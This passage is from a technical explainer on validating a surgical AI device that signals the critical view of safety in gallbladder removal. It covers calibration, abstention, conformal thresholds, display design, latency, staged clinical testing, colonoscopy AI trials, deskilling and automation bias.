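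Augmentation is the best first step for the green mark because it takes little work and has large measured benefits. However, it improves results on the corruption test more than it improves robustness in practice, since the network may learn features specific to the simulated smoke. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) guards against this when testing a system that detects segmentation failures. It trains the system on five types of corruption and tests it on a sixth, then repeats this with a different type held out. The green-mark team could do the same during development. If false clearances are much more common under the held-out type than under the types used in training, the device is likely to have similar trouble with any degradation missing from the team's list.

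## Checking confidence scores and refusals to answer

Even a network trained on degraded video will receive some images it can't judge, such as those taken outside the body or those showing anatomy unlike anything in the training data. The safest response is to abstain, which means the device gives no output when its input or confidence fails a set test. Abstaining helps only if the test catches the images the classifier is likely to get wrong, and the classifier's own confidence score doesn't reliably identify them.

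### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

A CNN's scores run from 0 to 1, but the way it computes them doesn't ensure that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right, and ordinary training can make it worse. Training usually minimises the log-loss, which for a yes-or-no score p is −ln(p) when the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the scores closer to 0 and 1.

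*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer CNN with a newer 110-layer one on everyday photographs. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the test error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the test log-loss got worse.

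The green mark's score is the product of three condition scores, which creates a further problem. Suppose all three are 0.9 and each is perfectly calibrated. Their product, 0.73, is the right probability only if the conditions are independent. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.7, if no two conditions ever fail together, to 0.9, if all three always fail together. The team therefore has to check the calibration of the final score.

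### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, the team groups test operations into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its operations that had the view. A plot of these pairs is called a reliability diagram, and perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of operations in each bin:

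ECE = Σ (operations in bin / all operations) × |share with the view − average score|

The figures below are invented and come from 1,000 operations, with one clip from each. The mark appears at a score of 0.7.

| Score | Operations | Average score | Share with the view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 200 | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| 0.7 and above | 100 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

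The ECE is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.9 points, which looks acceptable even though the scores that produce a green mark are poorly calibrated. Surgeons see the mark only when the score is at least 0.7, and 40 of the 100 marks are wrong, when the scores imply 10. Guo and colleagues suggest measuring the largest gap in any bin, here 30 points, for high-risk uses. The acceptance criterion for the green mark should limit the gap among scores of at least 0.7.

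A well-calibrated device can still be useless. If surgeons reach the view in a tenth of operations, a device that always gives a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish those operations from the rest. Better recognition also doesn't guarantee better calibration. Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, classified the tissues visible as a surgeon enters the abdomen. Their complete system had an average F1 score of 0.507, compared with 0.440 for single frames, but a simpler version with only learned smoothing over time had a lower log-loss.

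The SAGES challenge assessed teams' confidence scores separately from accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a score and its target (lower is better). Alapatt and colleagues report a best result of 0.022, against 0.124 for the baseline system. The team with the highest accuracy came ninth on the Brier score, and the two rankings were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.38). The target reflected the surgeons' confidence as well as their votes. If all three rejected a condition with a confidence of 0.58, the average in the test set, the target was 0.21 rather than 0. A good Brier score in the challenge therefore shows that a system reproduces surgeons' hesitation, not that a majority of surgeons would accept 80% of the frames scored 0.8.

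### Temperature scaling and why it can fail

The most common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant T before converting it into a score. The team chooses the T that gives the lowest log-loss on labelled recordings used for neither training nor testing. As *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains, networks are commonly overconfident, so the best T is usually above 1, which makes the scores less extreme. With T = 2, for example, a raw output of 2.2 becomes 1.1, which lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75.

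Scaling the final score in this way doesn't change which clips score higher than others. If the team moves the threshold to match, the device shows the same green marks, including the wrong ones. If the team leaves the threshold at 0.7, a clip now needs an original score of about 0.84, so the device becomes stricter. The team therefore can't judge false clearances from the calibration after fitting T, and needs to test the device again with its final threshold.

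One constant can't correct every pattern of error. In the invented table, lowering a score of 0.90 to 0.60 would take a T of about 5.4, but that T would also raise a score of 0.05 to 0.37. The best T can be large even when the ECE is small. An object detector for surgical video in *Enhancing Surgical Documentation through Multimodal Visual-Temporal Transformers and Generative AI* (2025) had an ECE of only 0.0075 before scaling, but its best T was 1.86, which would turn a yes-or-no score of 0.90 into 0.77. Most of its scores may have been so close to 0 or 1 that scaling hardly moved them.

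The main weakness is distribution shift. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to fit T come from the same distribution as the data in later use. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted T on one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. The ECE improved slightly at best, while confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of model and disease. The fitted T was below 1, which pushes all scores towards the extremes, including those of wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a T fitted on clear satellite images barely changed the ECE under heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

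A change in how often surgeons reach the view also worsens calibration, even if the images look the same. Suppose a score of 0.90 is right 90% of the time at the 29% rate of the SAGES training videos. The same score would be right 85% of the time at the 21% rate of the test videos, and 71% of the time where surgeons reach the view in a tenth of operations. The team should therefore measure calibration at each external hospital and on degraded video, and report the average score of the false clearances as well as the ECE.

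### Spotting unsuitable images

The confidence score can be high even for an image the network can't classify reliably, so the device needs other checks. The simplest checks measure brightness, contrast and sharpness, and look for repeated frames. They are fast, and they can give the surgeon a reason for a refusal, such as a dirty lens. However, they won't reject a sharp image just because it shows unusual anatomy.

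The device can catch unfamiliar content by measuring how far each image's internal features, as computed by the network, lie from those of the training images. The team might set the distance limit so that 2% of suitable images exceed it. This method works well for drapes or an unknown instrument, but badly for inflamed tissue that resembles a finished dissection, because the resemblance that misleads the classifier also makes the distance small.

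Another approach is to train several networks and abstain when they disagree. If five networks score a clip 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35, the average of 0.73 would produce a green mark, but the spread is a good reason to withhold it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the mark is right, because networks trained on the same videos can share a mistake. Averaging several networks also doesn't ensure calibration. In the SAGES challenge, four of the top five teams for accuracy averaged several networks, but only one of the top five for the Brier score did.

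*Preserving privacy in surgical video analysis using a deep learning classifier* (Lavanchy, Vardazaryan and colleagues, 2023) describes OoBNet, the best-tested detector of unsuitable surgical images. It was built to protect privacy by finding frames taken outside the body, which may show staff or a clock. OoBNet combines a small CNN with a network that retains information from earlier frames. Its AUC was 99.97% on 12 test videos from the Strasbourg hospital that supplied the training data. On two sets of videos from several hospitals, its AUC averaged 99.94% for stomach bypass and 99.71% for gallbladder removal.

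OoBNet missed 557 out-of-body frames. The paper reports this as 0.5% of 111,974 frames, although the frame counts of its three test sets add up to 211,974. Either total makes the miss rate look low, because most frames were inside the body. OoBNet missed 1.4% of the roughly 39,000 out-of-body frames, and between 1% and 11% of those in each of the six groups of external videos. Smoke, fog and blood reduced its performance, and it sometimes classed tissue very close to the lens as outside the body. The green-mark device could use such a detector, but only with a threshold suited to its own risks. Lavanchy and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 over the 0.73 that gave the best F1 score because the higher threshold missed more private frames.

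Withdrawing the camera can also cause errors after it returns. Bayat, Kirtac and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Against Out of Distribution Video Frames in Online Surgical Workflow Recognition*, studied this in systems where one network describes each frame and another follows the sequence to name the stage of surgery. Surgeons take the camera out at unpredictable times, often to clean it, and the unfamiliar frames disrupt the second network. Bayat and colleagues modified the system to withstand these interruptions, and the change was effective on a large set of gallbladder operations. The device must therefore hide the green mark while the camera is out and also keep those frames out of its memory.

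*Meta-SurDiff* (2025) identifies two sources of uncertainty in recognising the stages of an operation, ambiguous frames and stages that are rare in the training data, and estimates confidence for each frame. *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a monitor for networks that outline surgical instruments. The monitor combines the network's confidence with the shape of the outline, its change since the last frame and the quality of the image, and takes about half a millisecond per frame.

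The monitor ranked failed frames above correct ones with an AUC of 0.814 on types of degradation absent from its training. Entropy, a standard measure of how undecided a network's scores are, had an AUC of 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. The network was often confident when it was wrong. Among degraded frames alone, the monitor still separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.946, so it was detecting more than poor image quality.

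The monitor still isn't ready for an operating room. At moderate degradation, it raised false alarms on 40.4% of correctly outlined frames. With a single alarm threshold for all degradation strengths, it missed 10% of failures overall but 50.5% of those under the mildest degradation. Separate thresholds for each strength evened out the misses but raised false alarms under the mildest degradation from 12.8% to 58.7% of correctly outlined frames. With a different outlining network, plain entropy outperformed the monitor, so a manufacturer can't assume that a check will work as well after a change of classifier. The clean test video came from only three operations, and resampling whole operations gave a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.99 for an AUC of 0.877.

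### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction takes any score, calibrated or not, and produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a 95% rate, the green-mark team could proceed as follows:

1. It collects 299 labelled operations that played no part in training and takes one clip from each.
2. For each clip, it subtracts the score of the right answer from 1. The result is large when the classifier was badly wrong.
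3. It sorts the results and takes the 285th smallest, because 0.95 × (299 + 1) = 285. Suppose this is 0.62.
4. For a new clip, the device keeps every answer whose score is at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

If the new clip scores 0.8 for "view" and 0.2 for "no view", only "view" remains in the set of possible answers and the mark can appear. If both answers score 0.5, both remain and the device abstains. Over many new clips, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time.

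The guarantee is an average, so errors can still concentrate in one kind of operation. Xiang and colleagues' standard threshold, which let through too many disputed videos, was conformal. They calibrated it only on videos without the view, which is the right choice for the green mark because it directly limits false clearances.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, while a manufacturer has only one. To deal with this, Xiang and colleagues designed their strictest rule to pick the most permissive threshold at which a statistical test supports, with 90% confidence, a 10% limit in every protected group. In 1,000 simulated calibrations, this rule broke at least one limit in 1.6% of cases, compared with 32% when using the strictest of the groups' ordinary conformal thresholds. On the test videos, the rule confirmed 2 of the 39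 disputed cases instead of 8, though it again confirmed few genuine views in time. It needs at least 22 calibration videos per protected group for a 10% limit and 230 for a 1% limit.

All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data stays the same under any reordering (*Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation*, 2025). Consecutive video frames are unlikely to meet this assumption because each one closely resembles its neighbours, and shuffling them with frames from other operations would destroy that pattern. A device could be right on 95% of frames across 20 equally long operations but wrong on every frame of one of them, so the high average would not protect that patient.

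Calibrating on one number per operation solves this problem. Xiang and colleagues take the lowest score in each three-second span of the 90 seconds before clipping, then use the highest of those scores. A limit on that number covers the whole 90 seconds, even if the frames are very similar.

Differences between whole operations can also break the assumption. A new camera breaks it, and a new surgeon may too. Even between the SAGES training and test videos, the experts' votes differed by more than chance would plausibly explain, and Xiang and colleagues accept that no exact guarantee covers their system as they ran it. A conformal guarantee is a sound way to choose a threshold, but the team still has to test that threshold at other hospitals.

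### What refusals cost

Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 clips, or 5%. After it refuses 150 clips, it makes 12 errors in the remaining 850, or 1.4%. The refusals are well aimed, since refusing 150 clips at random would have left the error rate at about 5%. But the model would have been right on 112 of the refused clips, and the gain looks different once the team separates the operations with inflamed gallbladders:

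| | Inflamed | Not inflamed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Errors without refusals | 35 (17.5%) | 15 (1.9%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Clips refused | 120 (60%) | 30 (3.8%) | 150 (15%) |
| Clips answered | 80 | 770 | 850 |
| Errors in answered clips | 6 (7.5%) | 6 (0.8%) | 12 (1.4%) |

The model refuses to answer 60% of the inflamed cases, where surgeons most need help. On the inflamed cases it does answer, its error rate is 7%, five times the advertised 1.4%. Refusing is safer than answering badly, but the low advertised rate comes mostly from easy operations that the surgeon could have managed without the device. At an emergency hospital where half the gallbladders are inflamed, the same model would refuse 32% of clips and be wrong on 2.8% of those it answered.

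An error rate measured after refusals therefore means little without the share of cases refused, both overall and in each important group. To compare two ways of choosing refusals, testers should make both refuse the same share, as *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization* (2026) does for a system that locates surgical actions. For the green mark, the team should count false clearances as a share of all operations without the view, whether or not the device abstained, because the harm calculation used that rate. The team also needs a limit on abstention, for the same reason it needs a minimum sensitivity. If the protocol allowed the device to abstain in at most 30% of inflamed cases, the model in the table would fail.

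A device that could abstain whenever surgeons were likely to disagree about the view would be useful. Xiang and colleagues tried to predict such disagreement, but their predictions distinguished disputed videos from videos showing the view with an AUC of only 0.63. Raising the threshold where the model predicted disagreement led the system to confirm fewer genuine views than a single strict threshold did.

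### What the surgeon sees when the device abstains

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) observes that, in earlier work on high-stakes decisions, abstention is valuable when paired with a fallback that suits the workflow. The green-mark device as first described has no such fallback. It adds nothing to the screen when the classifier classifies the view as inadequate, and it would also add nothing if smoke prevented a classification or the software had crashed. The manufacturer should give each of these three states its own display. The times below are illustrative.

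| State | What the surgeon sees | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| View judged reached | Green mark | Until the score drops or an input check fails, then off within 2 seconds |
| View not confirmed | Empty grey ring | Until the score stays above the threshold for 3 seconds |
| Not assessing | Crossed-out grey ring with the reason, such as "smoke" or "camera outside body" | At least 3 seconds, and until the image has been suitable for 3 seconds |
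| Device fault | "Device off" in words | Until staff restart the device and it passes a self-test |

"Not assessing" means that the device has produced no result, so its display must not use green, a tick or an empty screen, which could suggest that it has checked the image and found no problem. When the image becomes suitable again, the device should return to "view not confirmed" and require three new green seconds. It should never restore a mark from before the interruption, because the surgeon may have moved the tissue. The instructions for use should state that if the device is still not assessing when the surgeon is ready to clip, the surgeon has to verify the anatomy as if the device were not there.

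The grey displays should be silent. Under Xiang and colleagues' strictest rule, the system confirmed the view in only 5 of every 100 test videos, so a surgeon would see "not confirmed" in nearly every operation. The researchers warn that frequent "not yet" messages could cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to a signal they see too often. Trials need to test whether surgeons can tell the states apart under pressure.

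Naming the missing condition would make the grey ring more helpful, but a surgeon who sees a warning about fat in the hepatocystic triangle may assume that the other two conditions are met. That assumption could be wrong, because Xiang and colleagues' main system flagged only 43% to 57% of missing conditions, depending on the condition. The display should therefore mark every condition as confirmed or not confirmed.

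The version of the device that locks the clip applier has no obviously safe fallback. If the applier stays locked while blood covers the lens, the surgeon may be unable to clip a bleeding artery. If it unlocks, the device gives no protection in the operations where the anatomy is hardest to see. The manufacturer would have to provide a manual override that works within a second or so and doesn't depend on the classifier, and test it with the software switched off.

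## Testing the complete system with surgeons

The manufacturer has to test the finished device, including its hardware and display, with the people who will use it. Recordings can show how often the green mark is wrong, but not whether a surgeon notices the error or whether the override for a locked clip applier works while an artery is bleeding.

### Five stages, from the bench to a trial

Testing should start where mistakes can't hurt anyone. The conditions for moving on are illustrative.

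| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests on the final hardware | Delay, crashes, behaviour when a cable fails | How surgeons respond | The mark goes out within 2 seconds in every fault test |
| Simulated operations | Whether surgeons understand the display and catch planted errors | Performance on real patients | Surgeons choose the wrong structure no more often with the device than without it, within a fixed margin |
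| Silent running in live surgery | False clearances and breakdowns in consecutive patients | Effects on surgeons' decisions | The frozen version meets the false clearance limit and works in at least 98% of operations |
| Small supervised study | Distraction, practical problems, early signs of harm | Whether patients benefit | No near miss traced to the device, and no design change outstanding |
| Controlled trial | Whether surgeons operate more safely with the device | Effects on rare injuries | The main outcome improves by the amount fixed beforehand |

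The usability standard IEC 62366-1 applies to the simulated operations, not to the bench tests. The manufacturer must describe the users and their surroundings, list the mistakes they could make, and choose the scenarios in which a mistake could cause harm. The manufacturer then improves the interface through formative evaluations (tests during design) and runs a summative evaluation of the final version. The standard sets neither a number of participants nor a pass rate. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in ten makes, but only a 26% chance if one in 50 makes it.

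The IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study) sets out how a surgical innovation should progress. Stage 0 is preclinical work and stage 1 is the first use in patients. In stage 2a, a small team refines the technique, and in stage 2b several centres study it and measure how long surgeons take to learn it. Stage 3 is normally a randomised trial and stage 4 is long-term follow-up.

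DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are checklists for reporting studies, and following them does not show that a device is safe. DECIDE-AI, for early live studies, has 17 items specific to AI. Researchers should report who the users were, how they trained, which version of the system they used, what changed during the study, how often users disagreed with the output, and every malfunction. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, including how the team handled unusable input and how the output contributed to decisions. Few surgical teams have used either checklist so far. Of the 113 studies in *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support*, one cited DECIDE-AI and none cited CONSORT-AI, although CONSORT-AI was mostly not applicable because all 113 were observational.

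### Measuring the delay from camera to display

Connecting the device should not change the delay in the surgeon's own picture. The delay between a change in the tissue and the matching change in the mark also matters.

Many teams measure only part of either delay. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, used software that timed each frame from capture to visualisation, and found a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds. That measurement starts after the camera's processor has handled the image, and software can't detect when the monitor lights up. To include the camera's processing and the monitor's delay, testers can point the camera at a flashing light and film the light and the monitor together at 240 frames a second. Counting the frames between the flash and its appearance on the monitor gives the delay to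 within about 4 milliseconds. To measure the mark's delay, they can play a recording in which the view disappears at a known moment and film the display in the same way.

The average delay is a poor measure of safety. If a device gives one score a second, a delay that affects only one score in 1,000 will occur three or four times in an hour-long operation. Testers should create the conditions that cause the longest delay and report how long it lasts. In Khan and colleagues' study, surgeons noticed a lag in one of six operations, the second of a long session, and the team attributed the lag to prolonged use of the computer. A bench test should therefore run for longer than any operating day, with recording switched on and every network active.

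Queues also cause delays. If 24 frames arrive each second and the computer can process only 20, the output is 10 seconds behind after one minute. The software has to discard old frames instead of keeping them to process later.

Suppose computing a score and updating the green mark takes 0.2 seconds. If the view disappears just after a score, the next score comes a second later and the mark goes out after 1.2 seconds. If the device misses that score, the mark stays on for 2.2 seconds, which exceeds the 2-second limit. A simple timer that removes the mark whenever a score is overdue would prevent this.

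### Smoothing trades flicker for lateness

A mark that flickers is distracting and hard to trust, so developers smooth the output over time, often by taking a majority vote over recent scores. With one score a second and a ten-second window, the display changes only when at least six of the last ten scores match the new answer. Even with a perfect classifier, the change takes six seconds. If one new score in five is wrong, it takes about 7.5 seconds on average.

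The table compares three rules, leaving out computing time. The last column assumes that 10% of scores are wrongly green and that these errors are independent.

| Rule | Time to turn on | Time to turn off | Chance that errors alone satisfy the rule at a given second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score only | 1 second | 1 second | 10% |
| Three green scores to turn on, one other score to turn off | 3 seconds | 1 second | 0.1% |
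| Majority of ten, ties change nothing | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.015% |

The majority vote has the best result in the last column, but real errors tend to persist. If a fold of tissue misleads the classifier for 20 seconds, all three rules show a false clearance. The vote also keeps the green mark on for six seconds after the classifier is correct again, which is long enough for a surgeon to place a clip. The second rule suits the green mark better because it delays showing the mark but removes it quickly.

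*Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* found that only 28% of the studies it reviewed reported a delay. Published delays often exclude the time added by smoothing. One live system for gallbladder surgery in that review had a delay of 33 milliseconds but kept each stage of the operation on the display for at least five seconds. The way a system marks anatomy can also reduce flicker without adding delay. In another study from the review, surgeons found the common bile duct more easily when the system marked it with tiles instead of a box, partly because the tiles flickered less.

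### Simulated operations

In the simplest simulation, surgeons watch recorded video and say what they would do next. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that highlights a zone where cutting endangers the bile duct. In a randomised pilot with videos, the system raised the share of safe choices about where to cut from 58% to 90%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. The same review describes an experiment in which anatomical overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers. Reviewers judged 70% of the changes safer, so about 8% of all answers changed without becoming safer, which would not be visible if a study reported only the net improvement.

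*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, 2026) has a study design worth copying. The study randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch videos with or without AI highlighting. Three videos showed real injuries, some of which the operating team had missed, and two comparable videos showed none. Including the videos without injuries meant that surgeons could not score perfectly by reporting an injury every time.

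To test the green mark, the simulation should deliberately show it in error, but only rarely and late in the series of videos. Surgeons who see three wrong marks in ten videos will soon stop trusting the device, which makes it look safer than it would be in a hospital where it is nearly always right and surgeons trust it more. Surgeons also can't pull tissue aside for a better look in a video, so some simulations should use animal tissue or a physical model, with a working clip applier and an assistant.

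Questionnaires can supplement these tests. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* used two common ones, the NASA Task Load Index for mental workload and the System Usability Scale. But surgeons can like a display they misunderstand, so the team should also interrupt the simulation, ask surgeons what an empty grey ring means, and count the wrong answers.

The simulation should also test the colour of the mark. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* warns against "green-light language that implies authorization to divide tissue", and a green mark just before clipping is a clear example. The manufacturer should compare it with a neutral display, such as a white label for each of the three conditions. If surgeons catch more planted errors with the labels, the manufacturer should remove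 the green mark, even if surgeons prefer it.

### Silent running in live surgery

During silent running, also called shadow mode, the device analyses live operations but doesn't show its output to the surgeon, so a wrong mark can't mislead the surgeon. The test includes every patient on the operating list, even those whose recordings nobody would have donated. The team must decide beforehand what an observer should do if they see a danger that the surgeon has missed.

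SurgFlow, a research system from Strasbourg that recognises stages, instruments, anatomy and the critical view, ran this way in three gallbladder operations. BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room* describes its several networks running in parallel on hardware designed for operating rooms. The main outcome measured was the rate of malfunctions. Three operations are enough to show that the system can run during surgery, but too few to show much about how often it fails.

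A larger study by Leifman and colleagues in 2024 covered 40 elective gallbladder removals. The system agreed with the operating surgeon in 33 of the 34 operations where the surgeon reported the view and in all six where the surgeon did not. Even with no errors in those six, the true rate of false clearances could be as high as 39%. The surgeon's own report is also a poor reference, as Dayan and colleagues found in Tel Aviv.

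Leifman's surgeons reached the view more often during the study, although they couldn't see the output. This was probably due to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them. Silent running is therefore not a neutral baseline, and the team should also collect recordings from before the surgeons heard about the study.

### The first operations with a visible output

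Khan and colleagues' October 2026 study is a good model for a small supervised study. Their system outlines structures during pituitary surgery, where the surgeon works through the nose between the carotid arteries. The team followed IDEAL stage 1 and DECIDE-AI, with one lead surgeon at one London hospital. The surgeon's main picture stayed unchanged, and the outlines appeared on a second monitor only when someone pressed a foot pedal.

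The system worked in six of eight operations. In the other two, both on the same day, the computer failed to start because of a fault in its boot settings, which a test on recordings would not have found. Observers saw no significant distraction and no complication linked to the system. The median usability score was 78 out of 100, and median trust was 4.3 out of 7.

Reviewers who did not know whether AI had been used scored surgical skill at an average of 27.2 out of 30 in the six operations with AI, slightly below the hospital's earlier average of 28.6. The AI probably didn't cause the difference, because the two operations in which the computer failed to start averaged 27.0, but there were too few operations to be sure.

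The first version drew the safe zone over a carotid artery. In the test before the study, the model had found only 13.6% of the carotid area, and the team had not set a formal performance threshold in advance. The team retrained the model between sessions, using four versions in six operations. Repeated changes are normal in stage 1 and help to find faults, but because of them the six operations don't validate any one version. A manufacturer should freeze the green mark's software before the controlled trial and restart the trial if a change could affect the output.

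### Trials in surgery up to 2026

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* searched the literature up to 15 August 2026. Of 39 studies that developed or evaluated a system, 24 had not gone beyond internal testing, six had reached the operating room and one had followed a system after deployment. None had randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to gallbladder removal with or without live AI and measured clinical outcomes, and none had shown that AI reduced bile duct injuries.

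*Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) evaluates a deployed system that assesses the critical view live. Three Chinese hospitals used SurgSmart and collected results from May to October 2024. Scores for the view rose significantly, and 15 of 18 surgeons improved, but there was no control group. The classifier was mediocre, with average F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72 for the three conditions, and Leifman's surgeons had improved without seeing any output. Some of SurgSmart's benefit may therefore have come from surgeons knowing that someone was scoring them. In a trial of the green mark, the control group should also know about the recording and scoring.

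Feedback after surgery can also help. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*, ran a randomised trial of AI-supported coaching with 18 surgeons from ten hospitals. Coached surgeons performed better and reached the critical view of safety more often. Because this coaching happens after surgery, it can't give a false clearance during an operation, so the manufacturer of a live device should have to explain why hospitals shouldn't buy coaching instead.

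Randomised trials of live guidance have begun. *A multicentre randomized controlled trial exploring the clinical usefulness* (Kitaguchi, Kosugi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that highlights anatomy during surgery. In Toronto, University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* randomises ten surgeons, who each remove five gallbladders with or without two AI models on a monitor. Experts who don't know which group the surgeon was in then judge from recordings whether the surgeon reached the critical view. The planned completion date for this main outcome is June 2026. IHU Strasbourg's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* planned to enrol 40 elective patients.

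The Toronto trial is the closest to the trial needed to test the green mark, but it has only 25 operations in each group. It could reliably detect a rise from 15% to 50% in the share of operations where surgeons achieve the view, but not a rise to 30%. Its power is further reduced because operations by the same surgeon resemble each other. The system could therefore still be useful even if the trial finds no significant difference.

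### What the colonoscopy trials found

The evidence for polyp detection is much better. Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer. Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020) randomised 685 patients and found a rate of 54.8% with the AI system GI Genius and 40.4% without it. Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients and found a rate of 44.0% with AI and 35.9% without it. Doctors using AI also removed more harmless polyps.

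Most of the additional adenomas were small, and few small adenomas become cancer. Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues (2023) therefore counted advanced growths in 3,213 people who had tested positive for blood in the stool, and found them in 34.8% of patients with AI and 34.6% without. In 2025 an international guideline panel in the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI. An AI system can clearly improve an easily measured outcome and still do little for the one that matters. The same could happen in surgery if the green mark led surgeons to reach the critical view more often only in easy operations.

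Colonoscopy researchers have also blinded doctors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared a polyp detector with a sham system that produced false alerts, and the detection rate was 34% with the real system and 28% with the sham. A trial of the green mark can't use a sham, because random green marks could encourage a surgeon to cut the wrong duct. But the reviewers who judge the recordings can be blinded if the recordings don't include the mark.

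In another trial, the AI supported a decision not to act. BJS Academy's *Safety of artificial intelligence-assisted optical diagnosis for leaving colorectal polyps in situ* (2026) summarises a comparison in 875 patients between removing every polyp and leaving some in place with AI assistance. The adenoma detection rates were 46.5% and 44.7%, which met the trial's non-inferiority criterion. This use of AI is closer to the green mark than ordinary polyp detection is, since the AI reassures the doctor. But a mistake here is easier to correct than a cut through the bile duct, because a doctor can remove a wrongly spared polyp at the next colonoscopy.

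### Loss of skill

Doctors may get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

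Critics objected that a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been busier. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over years.

The study addresses some of these concerns. The centres assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI by date, so doctors couldn't keep the AI for their harder patients. After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Neither the assignment by date nor the adjustment rules out an effect of workload. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. AI raised detection in most trials, so something else may have lowered it throughout that period, though a loss of skill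 or attention could produce the same pattern.

The study gives good reason to measure the effect but does not yet prove it. In a trial of the green mark, surgeons could do some operations without the device before, during and after the period of use, while a control group never used it. If the first group then reached the view less often without the device than the control group did, the manufacturer would have to warn hospitals about breakdowns and recommend regular practice without the mark.

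### Automation bias

Automation bias acts faster than loss of skill, because it can affect the first decision a person makes with a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

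| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so the gap between the columns overstates the harm if some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

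Later experiments on other tasks included that comparison. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding images that explained how the model reached its answer did not significantly help. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice led the experts to change a correct first answer in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make these changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

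The size of the effect varies a lot with the task, so none of these figures can replace a test of the green mark. The effect is consistently in the same direction, and neither seniority nor an explanation on the screen removed it.

### Is the surgeon's oversight enough?

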